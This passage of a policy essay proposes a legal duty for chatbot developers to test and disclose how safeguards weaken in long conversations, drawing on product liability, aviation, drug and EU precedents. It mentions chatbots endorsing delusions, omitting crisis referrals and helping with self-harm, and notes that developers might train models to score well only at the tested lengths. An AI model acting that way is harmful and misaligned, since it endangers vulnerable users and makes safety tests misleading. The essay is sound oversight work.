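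The duty also extends beyond the user. Reed Smith quotes the Restatement as requiring warnings to others who are "in a position to reduce or avoid the risk of harm". A teenager's parents fit that description well, which helps the Raines' argument that OpenAI should have warned families too.

A developer that sells its model to a deployer may be able to rely on the deployer to warn users. The American Law Institute reports that Utah's Supreme Court, in a case about an injured boat passenger, held that a maker may rely on an intermediary to give warnings if this is reasonable. Drug makers often rely on doctors in this way. But a doctor has medical training and a duty to the patient, while a small app company may lack the expertise to judge the risk and may not want to tell users about it. The company also can't pass on failure rates that the developer hasn't shared.

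These rules leave juries a lot of discretion. Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who drafted the Restatement's rules on products, call failure to warn "a doctrine in distress" and have long complained that plaintiffs can get to a jury with little more than rhetoric. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, they would require each plaintiff to propose a "reasonable alternative warning". Plaintiffs in the long-conversation cases could do so easily, because they could take most of the wording from OpenAI's own post, but it would be harder for them to prove that the warning would have changed anything.

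### A warning does not excuse an avoidable danger

Under the previous Restatement, an adequate warning generally protected the maker. The current one treats a warning as only one factor, as FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* explains. If a company can reasonably design a danger out of its product, it must do so rather than just warn about it.

FindLaw gives the example of a man who mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim. A prominent label on the tyre warned against this and showed a person being thrown into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. At oral argument in the Texas Supreme Court case *Uniroyal v. Martinez* (1996), the maker's lawyer called this "an obvious misuse of the tire" and pointed out that the company made no wheels. The injured man's lawyers, who won the case, replied that other tyre makers used a safer design.

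OpenAI's misuse defence in the Raine case resembles the tyre maker's, and the plaintiffs could give a similar answer. *DelusionEval* found that some companies' models discouraged self-harm far more often than others, so a safer design seems possible. But a developer can't copy a rival's secret training the way a tyre maker can copy a rival's safer part, and the rival's model may be worse in other ways. Plaintiffs would do better to point to changes the developer could have made itself at the time, such as turning memory off.

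Some states make this easier for injured people. New Hampshire's highest court refused to require them to prove that a safer alternative design existed, partly because it feared they would find that requirement impossible to meet, according to the New Hampshire federal district court's decision in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012).

### Duties that begin after the sale

The *Jenks* case concerned a warning that came too late. In July 2006, Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Textron, the manufacturer, had put its only warning about riding there on a dashboard decal, where someone on the back would not see it.

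Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of a person killed in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. One of Textron's lawyers asked for more details but apparently didn't pass the information on. Textron began adding the warning in 2008.

The judge predicted that New Hampshire would recognise a duty to warn after the sale and allowed the family to present evidence on it. He did not decide whether Textron had broken that duty. Under the Restatement's test, a reasonable company would warn its customers if four conditions hold:

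- It knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- It can reach them with a warning that they can act on.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Makers of machinery often struggle to meet the second and third conditions because equipment changes hands. The developer of a hosted chatbot can show every user a notice within hours, at almost no cost, but would probably dispute whether the risk was substantial and whether a user in crisis could act on a warning. The developer of an open-weight model faces the same difficulty as machinery makers, because it may not know who has downloaded the model.

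The court also held that the second condition depends on what a reasonable company would assume, not on what the injured person knew. Textron's decal suggested that it expected some customers not to know about the danger. OpenAI's August 2025 post could count against the company in the same way. The post is also rather like the decal, since a user deep in a conversation is unlikely to be looking at the company's website.

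### The Patriot's clock

An Army warning from the 1991 Gulf War shows what can happen when a warning about how long a system can run gives no number. The example is military and sets no legal precedent, but *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, provides unusually complete figures.

The Patriot air-defence system predicted where an incoming missile would appear next and searched only that area. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision whenever it converted the count for a calculation. The error grew with the count, so the search area slowly moved away from the target.

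| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

On 11 February 1991, the Army office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud missile once the shift reached 50%. Because the shift grew in proportion to time, the limit was 8 × 50/20, or about 20 hours. Army officials never did this calculation. They assumed that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time.

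Army officials released corrected Patriot software on 16 February. On 21 February they told Patriot users that "very long run times" could make the targeting inaccurate, without saying how long that was. Four days later, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, which had been running for more than 100 hours, failed to track a Scud. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Turning the system off and on would have reset its clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

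OpenAI's warning about "long interactions" has the same weakness as the Army's. Readers have to decide whether it applies to them, and people who talk to a chatbot for six hours a day may well consider that normal.

But the Army could work out its number from one measurement, because the error grew steadily with time. A chatbot's safeguards don't weaken at a steady rate, so a developer has to test conversations of several lengths.

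The Army learned of the fault only because Israeli commanders had used data recorders. American commanders had decided against using them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

### The Boeing 787's power limit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, warned airlines that the Boeing 787 could lose electrical power after 248 days because of a software fault. Boeing had found in laboratory tests that a counter in the plane's generator control units would overflow after running continuously for that long. If an airline had switched on all four main units at the same time, they would all go into failsafe mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose its alternating current, even in flight.

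Boeing sent instructions to operators on 19 April 2015. The FAA's order (Federal Register, 2015) took effect on 1 May, and the agency skipped the usual advance consultation because of the danger. Airlines had to power down each 787 at least every 120 days, and had a week to do this for any aircraft already overdue. The FAA estimated the labour cost at $85 each time.

The interval was less than half the time the fault needed to appear, so an airline that ran a few weeks late would still be safe. A developer would leave a similar margin by suggesting a new conversation well before the length at which its tests show more failures.

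The FAA called the order interim because Boeing was still writing new software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave airlines 12 months from November 2018 to install it. The power-downs continued on each aircraft until the software was installed, so this temporary measure could last more than four years.

The 787 had other faults of this kind. In 2016 the FAA ordered regular power cycling because all three flight control modules might reset together after 22 days of continuous power. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required the same for a monitoring function that could fail after 51 days and leave both pilots reading false airspeeds or altitudes. The agency told other countries' aviation authorities about that fault in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020), dated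 the day after it signed the order. New software later ended the 22-day requirement, according to the FAA.

One aircraft thus had three time limits for three faults. A chatbot could also start endorsing delusions at one conversation length and stop mentioning crisis lines at another, so a single figure for when its safeguards weaken would be wrong for at least one of these faults.

The FAA addressed its orders to airlines because passengers can't power down an aircraft. By the same reasoning, a developer should give its figures on weakening safeguards to deployers that can reset their customers' conversations. In ChatGPT's own app, though, the user is both the person at risk and the one who decides whether to continue.

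### What a tampon box tells its buyer

Tampons are a closer match for a product that ordinary people use alone. Their use is associated with toxic shock syndrome. The federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *User labeling for menstrual tampons*, lets manufacturers put the details in a leaflet, but the box must then carry a short prescribed alert saying that the syndrome is "a rare but serious disease that may cause death".

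Few software warnings are as specific as the one tampon manufacturers must give about toxic shock syndrome. They must list the first symptoms and tell users to remove the tampon at once and get medical help if these appear. They must also disclose that the reported risk is higher for teenage girls and women under 30, and that an estimated 1 to 17 cases occur each year per 100,000 menstruating women and girls.

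Tampon boxes must state absorbency in standard terms. "Regular", for example, means 6 to 9 grams in a test that the FDA prescribes. A buyer can therefore compare brands and follow the advice to choose the lowest absorbency she needs.

The FDA deals with wear time for tampons mainly by restricting advertising; the labelling rule doesn't say how long to wear one. In 2000, the agency said it did not permit makers to promote tampons for more than eight hours' wear. HealthDay reports that the FDA advises consumers to change them every four to eight hours. An equivalent rule for chatbots would stop a company from promoting a companion for all-night conversation if it had tested only short conversations.

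### Reporting before the cause is certain

FDA rules require American drug makers to add a warning to a prescription drug's label as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal association between the drug and a clinically significant hazard, even if nobody has definitely established the cause. A maker can usually strengthen a warning immediately and get the agency's approval afterwards. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the Supreme Court held that the maker bears the main responsibility for its label, even though the FDA approves it. Makers must also report serious, unexpected reactions to the agency within 15 days.

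This standard would suit the current evidence on chatbots. Researchers haven't fully separated the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content, and a company could use this uncertainty to justify saying nothing for years. A drug company with results like GPT-5.4's in *DelusionEval* would find it hard to stay silent. However, a drug's clinical trials provide a baseline for judging later reports, and chatbots are released without such trials.

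Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers of most household goods must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Commission's rules define "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that isn't sure it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

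Under the rules, it is also assumed that important information will ordinarily reach the chief executive within five days. With such a rule, the time limit for reporting could begin with a letter like the one to Textron, even if the lawyer who received it told nobody. It might also begin with a complaint to a chatbot company's support team, like Allan Brooks's, if the complaint reached someone able to see its significance.

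Reporting doesn't amount to admitting a defect, and the law generally keeps the report confidential until the Commission takes action, such as agreeing a recall. Companies therefore have less to fear from reporting early, but the public may hear about the danger much later.

The Commission probably couldn't apply these rules to ChatGPT. Congress wrote the underlying law in 1972 to cover an "article" sold to consumers, which most naturally means a physical object. The law would more easily cover a talking toy with a chatbot inside.

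### Europe's new liability law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, including AI software used over the internet. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were careful, and the harm can include medically recognised damage to psychological health. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring in these rules, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

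Under the directive, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". A court asks what safety the public is entitled to expect, allowing for foreseeable lapses by children or by people who aren't concentrating. A developer that had warned that its safeguards weaken in long conversations could therefore still be liable if people were entitled to expect them to hold. The court would also consider the warning, because it must take into account how a company presents its product and what instructions it gives.

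A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence for software still under its control, including when the defect comes from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety. A developer that can change its chatbot after release clearly has that control, so it would be responsible for an update that made long conversations more dangerous and for failing to supply a necessary repair. But releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a developer has less reason to hide an improvement.

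A developer can also defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This would be difficult to prove now that outside researchers have measured how safeguards weaken in long conversations.

The directive requires a developer to disclose information only in court, after an injured person presents a plausible claim. The developer must then hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This can include new documents compiled from information it already has, so a judge could order a developer to split its existing test grades by position in the conversation, which no system card currently does. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the product was defective unless the developer proved otherwise. The court could also ease the burden of proof for someone who would otherwise have to explain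 how an AI system works.

A deployer can't leave disclosure entirely to the developer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, though not for lost money. The developer can be liable too, as the maker of a defective component.

The directive treats software as a product but not information, a gap that could matter a great deal for chatbots. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled under the old directive that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's harmful reply is also just information. An injured user would answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the reply. The user's reading seems better, but no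 court has yet tested it under the new directive.

The new rules cover only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless an update changes them so substantially that they count as new. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal of a separate proposal on AI liability. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that European lawmakers were split over reviving the proposal.

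### How far the comparisons hold

| Rule or case | Who must hear of the fault | How soon | How precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement, at sale | Users and others able to prevent harm | By the time of sale | A "reasonable" warning |
| Restatement, after sale | People the maker can identify and reach | When a reasonable company would warn | A warning they can act on |
| Patriot (no legal duty) | Crews, in practice | 10 days after the Israeli data arrived | "Very long run times" |
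| Boeing 787, first fault | Airlines | Order in force 12 days after Boeing's message | Power down at least every 120 days |
| Tampons | Buyers | On or in every box | Symptoms, incidence and absorbency |
| Prescription drugs | Doctors and patients | On reasonable evidence of a causal link | The particular hazard |
| Consumer products | The Commission | Within 24 hours, after a short investigation if needed | The defect and the known injuries |
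| EU directive | An injured claimant | When a court orders it | Relevant evidence, including new compilations |

The 787's counter overflows at the same point every time, whereas a chatbot can answer the same message well once and badly the next time. A developer could still disclose the fault precisely by reporting a failure rate with a margin of error. Tampons also vary, and the FDA requires makers to test enough of them to be 90% confident that at least 90% fall within the absorbency range on the box. Chatbot failures are harder to measure than absorbency, which a laboratory can find by weighing the tampon, because someone has to judge whether a reply encouraged a delusion.

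A chatbot also has no fixed point of failure like the aircraft's day 248. Its replies may get worse from the first few messages, so any limit depends on how many failures the developer or regulator will accept. Users could mistake the limit for a promise that shorter conversations are safe. Reaching the limit is also a weaker sign of danger than on an aircraft, since a 400-message thread about tax may carry almost no risk.

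Starting a new chatbot thread is also a less reliable reset than powering down a 787. Powering down returns the plane's counter to zero, but a chatbot's memory can carry an old conversation into the new thread.

A notice of a chatbot's failure rates can go out of date within months, while the text on a tampon box can stay accurate for years. But a company can correct an on-screen notice in minutes, without having to recall old packaging.

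The legal comparison is weakest in the United States, where courts may still treat chatbots as services, which the Restatement's rules on products do not cover. A statute or regulation that expressly covered chatbots would avoid this dispute.

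## How a disclosure duty could be written into deployment policy

A statute could settle in one sentence whether its disclosure duty covers chatbots. The harder part is specifying what a developer must test for, how much evidence triggers the duty, and what must happen next. A developer could voluntarily adopt the same terms in its model release policy, but could also drop them when they became inconvenient.

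The seven-part clause below is an illustration and isn't taken from any bill or company policy. A regulator would have to choose its own numbers.

### Which failures count

A broad definition of harm covers failures nobody has thought of yet, but also many too minor to be worth disclosing. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate liability bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, counts physical injury, mental anguish, and financial and reputational injury as harm. If a disclosure duty were that broad, a developer might have to warn users that its chatbot gives slightly worse tax advice late in a conversation. A short list of harms is easier to test against, but companies will neglect whatever it leaves out, so the regulator needs the power to add to it.

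> *Illustrative clause, part 1.* The duty covers a chatbot that (a) helps a user harm themselves or someone else, (b) endorses or adds to a delusion, or (c) does not point a user in crisis towards help.

### The knowledge problem

If a policy requires developers to disclose a weakness only once they know about it, they have a financial reason not to test for it. As an invented example, suppose a test costs $200,000 and has an even chance of finding a failure, and disclosing that failure would cost the developer $10 million in lost customers. Testing would then cost $5.2 million on average, and not testing would cost nothing. Despite this incentive, a developer might still test to avoid later lawsuits or to fix the fault early.

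The AI LEAD Act, like the Restatement, would cover risks that a developer "reasonably should have foreseen". But a court would decide which risks those were, probably years later. The bill also ties knowledge to the time the product "left the developer's control", which is as hard to apply to a hosted chatbot as the Restatement's time of sale.

The model bill by Winters and colleagues would make a chatbot provider liable for injuries its product causes even if it "exercised all reasonable care", so ignorance would be no defence. But test records could help an injured user prove what caused the harm, which gives a cautious lawyer for the provider a reason to prefer that none exist.

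A duty to test safeguards at stated conversation lengths deals with the problem more directly. If developers must also publish the results, anyone can see when results are missing, so the penalty for skipping a test only has to exceed what the developer would save by skipping it.

The conversation lengths tested also matter. Salmani and Lewis found that most of the decline they measured had happened by the sixth reply, so a test that started at message 20 would miss it. The illustration starts at the first reply and goes up to 400 messages, roughly where *DelusionEval* found GPT-5.4 discouraging self-harm less often. Developers may train their models to do well at exactly these lengths, so the regulator should sometimes test at other lengths without notice.

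> *Illustrative clause, part 2.* Before releasing a model or an update that could affect these failures, the developer must test for them at the first reply and at messages 20, 100 and 400, counting messages from both sides. If a product limits threads to a shorter length, the developer may stop at that limit. A court or regulator must treat a developer that skips a test as having known what the test would have found.

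The last sentence works only if someone can run the missing test later, so the developer would have to keep a copy of each version it releases.

### How large a test has to be

A small test can miss a real difference or report one that is only chance. Researchers often accept a 5% risk of a false alarm (5% significance) and a 20% risk of missing a real difference (80% power). For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed at each length is then roughly

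n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 comes from the two accepted risks. With GPT-5.4's rates of 30.0% and 41.1%, this gives 7.85 × 0.452 ÷ 0.0123, or about 290.

| Kind of failure | Early rate | Later rate | Conversations at each length | Failures expected, early and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 30.0% | 41.1% | About 290 | 87 and 119 |
| Common, near the middle of the scale | 45% | 55% | About 390 | 176 and 215 |
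| Rare | 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

Four hundred conversations at each length are enough to detect a rise of ten percentage points from any starting rate, because they are enough even near 50%, where a difference of that size is hardest to detect. Even a small developer could run that many with simulated users.

Comparing two conversation lengths takes about 80 times as many conversations for the rare failure as for GPT-5.4's, although the rare failure's rise is larger in relative terms. That would be 47,000 conversations for one failure in one model, nearly as many as Transluce simulated for 77 model versions. If a developer ran only 290 conversations at the later length, it would have a 56% chance of seeing no failures even with a true failure rate of 0.2%, and could then truthfully report a perfect score.

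For rare and serious harms, a ceiling on the failure rate is more practical than a comparison between short and long conversations. If a chatbot failed in 0.1% of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A developer with 3,000 clean conversations can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. With one failure, it would need about 4,700 conversations for the same confidence. Meeting the ceiling shows that failures are rare at every length tested, but not whether the safeguard weakens. A 0.1% ceiling is also demanding. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 helped with harm in 0.7% of its short-history replies about violence, though the sample was small.

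The policy could require the developer to repeat the test after a serious incident in real use. Triggering the disclosure duty after any single confirmed case would be simpler, but for a product with hundreds of millions of users, the duty might never end.

> *Illustrative clause, part 3.* For failures (b) and (c), the duty begins when a test of at least 400 conversations at each length finds a statistically significant rise in the failure rate after the first reply. For failure (a), it begins when the developer cannot show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 at every length.

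These calculations assume the conversations are independent. Four hundred replies from six people's transcripts would reveal much less. Rare failures are also hard to grade. If software wrongly flagged 1% of good replies, it would flag about 235 of them in 23,500 conversations, far more than the 24 or 47 real failures. People would have to reread everything it flagged, and they still wouldn't see the failures it missed.

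### Who hears, and how soon

Deployers should learn that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations before the public does, because they need time to change their products. This head start should last only a few days, since it makes a leak more likely. The regulator needs the test conversations as well as the failure rates by conversation length, but the public needs only the failure rates.

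A short deadline also means acting on some false alarms. Part 3 makes six comparisons, checking three later lengths against the first reply for each of two failures. Even if nothing had weakened, the chance of at least one apparent rise could be as high as one in seven. Repeating the test on new conversations would make false alarms very rare, but a real rise that a single test catches 80% of the time would show up in both tests only 64% of the time. As a compromise, the illustration requires disclosure after the first test and product changes only after the second.

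> *Illustrative clause, part 4.* The developer must give the failure rates to its deployers and the regulator within three working days of a result that triggers the duty. It must publish them within ten working days, marked as unconfirmed if it has not yet repeated the test. If the result comes before release, the developer must publish it at release, with any required changes already in place.

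### A vague notice and a specific one

The following notices are also illustrations. A company could write:

> Our safety features may be less reliable in long conversations.

Or it could write:

> This chat has passed 100 messages. As it gets longer, the chatbot is more likely to leave out advice to get help when someone is in danger. You can start a new chat without this history, or contact a crisis line.

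The vague notice, like the Army's warning about "very long run times" for the Patriot, leaves readers to guess whether it applies to them. A company could show it on every screen without testing anything, and would have no reason to change it after the next update. The specific notice gives a conversation length, a failure and a step the user can take, so if a new test proves it wrong, the company has to correct it. It would also be more likely to meet the standard in the AI LEAD Act, which is whether a warning gives an ordinary user enough information about both the risk and "safe use".

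The specific notice has drawbacks. It is three sentences long and describes only one failure, so a chatbot with two might need a second notice. The percentages belong on a linked page, because they come from deliberately difficult cases and would lead most users to overestimate their own risk. If chatbot users behave like the gamblers who saw pop-ups, most will close even a good notice and carry on, so the developer has to do more when the fault is large or persists.

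### A graded response

How much a developer must do could depend on how far the chatbot's failure rate rises in long conversations. Measuring that rise in relative terms would be unfair to models that rarely fail. An increase from 2% to 4% doubles the failure rate but adds only two failures per 100 conversations, while GPT-5.4's smaller relative rise adds 11 per 100. The illustration therefore uses percentage points. It also sets time limits so that a developer can't leave a notice up indefinitely instead of fixing the problem.

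> *Illustrative clause, part 5.* The developer must take each step below when its condition is met, and keep the earlier steps in place.

| Step | Condition | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish | The duty begins under part 3 | Inform the regulator, deployers and public, as in part 4 |
| 2. Notify | A second test confirms a rise of at least 10 points | Show a specific notice in the thread before the length at which the rise appeared |
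| 3. Change defaults | A confirmed rise of at least 20 points, or 30 days at step 2 without a repair | Turn memory off and offer a new thread, unless the user chooses otherwise |
| 4. Cap or withdraw | A confirmed rise of at least 40 points, or 60 days at step 3 without a repair | Stop threads before that length, or withdraw the model |

A developer that can't meet the ceiling for helping with harm would start at step 2 and move up over time. GPT-5.4 would also be at step 2 if a second test confirmed its rise. A chatbot whose safeguards grow stronger in long conversations would never trigger the duty for failure (b) or (c).

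OpenAI's record suggests the time limits are demanding but possible to meet. Its first update came 38 days after it admitted, in August 2025, that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. If step 2 had begun on the day of the admission, OpenAI would have reached step 3 before the update but not step 4. If the update had then failed the repeat test, OpenAI would have had to limit conversation length or withdraw the model that November.

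A developer that caps threads at step 4 would need to provide the same advance notice and human help for users in crisis as the developer of any other capped product.

### When the duty ends

The duty to disclose should end only when the developer shows that any remaining rise in safeguard failures in long conversations is small. This usually takes more evidence than triggering the duty did. If the failure rate were 30%, the developer would need about 1,000 conversations at each length to show with 95% confidence that the rise is less than five percentage points. Ending the duty on a fixed date would encourage developers to wait, and ending it when they no longer found a statistically significant rise would encourage them to run tiny tests, which rarely find one.

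A developer could also pass by making first replies as bad as late ones, which would remove the rise. The illustration rules this out.

> *Illustrative clause, part 6.* For failures (b) and (c), the duty ends when a test of at least 1,000 new conversations at each length shows, with 95% confidence, that any rise is below five percentage points, and first replies are no less safe than in the old version. For failure (a), it ends when the model meets the ceiling in part 3. The developer must keep the old results online.

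### One release, from test to expiry

Tern, an invented developer, plans to release a model on 1 March. In February it runs 400 conversations at each of the four lengths for delusions, 400 at each for crisis referrals and 3,000 at each for help with harm, or 15,200 in total. It finds no case of help with harm and no significant rise in delusional replies. The share of replies that leave out a needed referral rises from 18% at the first reply to 19% at message 20, 22% at message 100 and 31% at message 400.

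Only the rise at message 400 is significant. Tern tells the regulator and its deployers within three working days, then retests with new conversations and finds 19% at the first reply and 30% at message 400. The rise exceeds ten points in both tests, so Tern has to reach step 2 before it can launch.

Tern releases the model on schedule, publishes the figures, and sets the specific notice to appear at message 100. It chose that point because it had found no significant rise there and didn't know where between messages 100 and 400 the rise began. It could have tested message 200 to narrow the range, and perhaps shown the notice to fewer people.

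Hearthside, an invented companion app, builds on Tern's model. Its threads often run past 400 messages, so it decides to offer users a new thread at message 100. Unlike Tern's system prompt, Hearthside's tells the chatbot to stay in character, so Hearthside repeats the referral test and gets 26% at the first reply. Tern's figures would not have shown this problem, because Hearthside's prompt caused it. Hearthside adds an instruction to break character in a crisis and tests again.

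Tern has no repair ready by 31 March, so step 3 begins. Tern turns memory off by default and offers a new thread at message 100. On 20 April it finishes an update and tests 1,000 new conversations at each length. The failure rate at the first reply has fallen from 18% to 12%. At message 400 it is 13%, with no larger rise in between. Allowing for chance, the true rise is unlikely to exceed 3.4 points. Tern publishes the new table, removes the notice and restores its old defaults. Hearthside must keep its own measures until it moves to the updated model.

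### Who is responsible, and who enforces it

Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer is liable as if it were the developer when it deliberately misuses the product or makes a "substantial modification". This is a change to the product's purpose or use that the developer did not authorise or reasonably expect. Developers expect their customers to write system prompts, so a deployer that weakened a safeguard through its system prompt could argue that it had not made a substantial modification. A disclosure clause should explicitly cover changes to system prompts.

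The bill deals better with a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's reach, because an injured person can then hold the deployer liable instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) gives a current example. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, and Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. A buyer or licensee in such a case should have to take over the duty to test and disclose along with the model.

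Developers that report early need some protection, or their lawyers will advise against running extra tests. The protection also needs limits, because a company with full immunity could file a report and leave the fault unfixed. The illustration removes the regulator's penalty for the fault itself but lets injured users sue. The AI LEAD Act is similar in one respect, since a court may consider a developer's compliance with safety rules but can still find the product defective.

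> *Illustrative clause, part 7.* The deployer must show the required notices, and must repeat the tests if it changes the chatbot's instructions or memory in a way that could affect the results. A developer or deployer that reports on time and takes the required steps pays no penalty for the failure itself, and its report is not an admission of a defect. It may withhold test prompts from the public and may wait up to 90 days to publish failure rates that would help someone build a weapon, but it must give the regulator everything immediately.

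Deployers need the test prompts to repeat the tests, but a developer with thousands of customers couldn't share the prompts without a leak. The developer could instead run the tests itself with each deployer's system prompt and return only the results.

Private lawsuits suit the clause's notice requirement better than its testing requirement, because a user can easily prove that a notice never appeared but would struggle to prove that a test used biased samples. Winters and colleagues divide enforcement in a similar way. Users could sue over missing notices and privacy violations, but only public authorities could enforce the monthly safety assessments. For missing notices, a user could recover up to $5,000 in total, or their actual losses if greater.

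Those authorities will need outside help to check the tests. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports, asked for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the government. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so some may soon be in place.

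### The duty-of-care proposals of late 2026

Many recent proposals rely on a duty of care, which requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harms without listing them. Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, argues that parents can't anticipate every way a chatbot might endanger a child. She also expects courts to ask less of a small startup than of a large company. The illustration is less flexible because its 400 conversations are the same for every company.

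On 30 November, her organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, set out a version close to the illustration. Developers and deployers would both owe the duty and would have to show reasonable care through safety evaluations and published results. It covers only harms to minors, so it would not have protected Allan Brooks, an adult.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill from March would protect users of any age. According to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), it would require chatbot developers to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent "reasonably foreseeable" harms. *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions Not New Problems* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that such vague language exposes developers to "a minefield of litigation" and diverts money from safety features. This is a fair criticism of a duty of care on its own,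 and a reason to add specific rules like those in the illustration, so that developers at least know which tests to run. Ambrose (2026) explains in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that ITIF favours transparency and targeted safeguards for children's chatbots, though it might still find the illustration's seven parts too many.

Congress is divided over whether to impose a duty of care even for children. In June the House removed the duty from an online safety package and passed it by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, which Nonnecke says includes a duty of care.

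Senate negotiators working on an advanced AI bill want developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under their proposal, the government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, has mentioned biological and nuclear threats. Anthropic's draft bill would block a model only above the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Long-conversation failures would probably fall outside both proposals. The negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, that could remove state protections for chatbot users without replacing them.

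The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House outlined in November, would let states pass stronger laws. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists incident reports and civil penalties among its measures. Under the later discussion draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would test models inside the companies against standards the government sets. The regulator could choose to include failure rates by conversation length in those standards. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and a developer may replace its default model several times before then. The draft's liability rules concern harm to third parties, as does Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). These provisions might help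 a stranger injured by an AI agent, but a chatbot's own user may not count as a third party.

A clause like the illustration may be most practical in the rules under a broader law. Congress or a state could impose the duty of care and tell a regulator to define the tests. The regulator could change the conversation lengths and thresholds as chatbots change. Breaking the rules could count as strong evidence that a developer had been careless, while the general duty would still cover failures that nobody had thought to test for.
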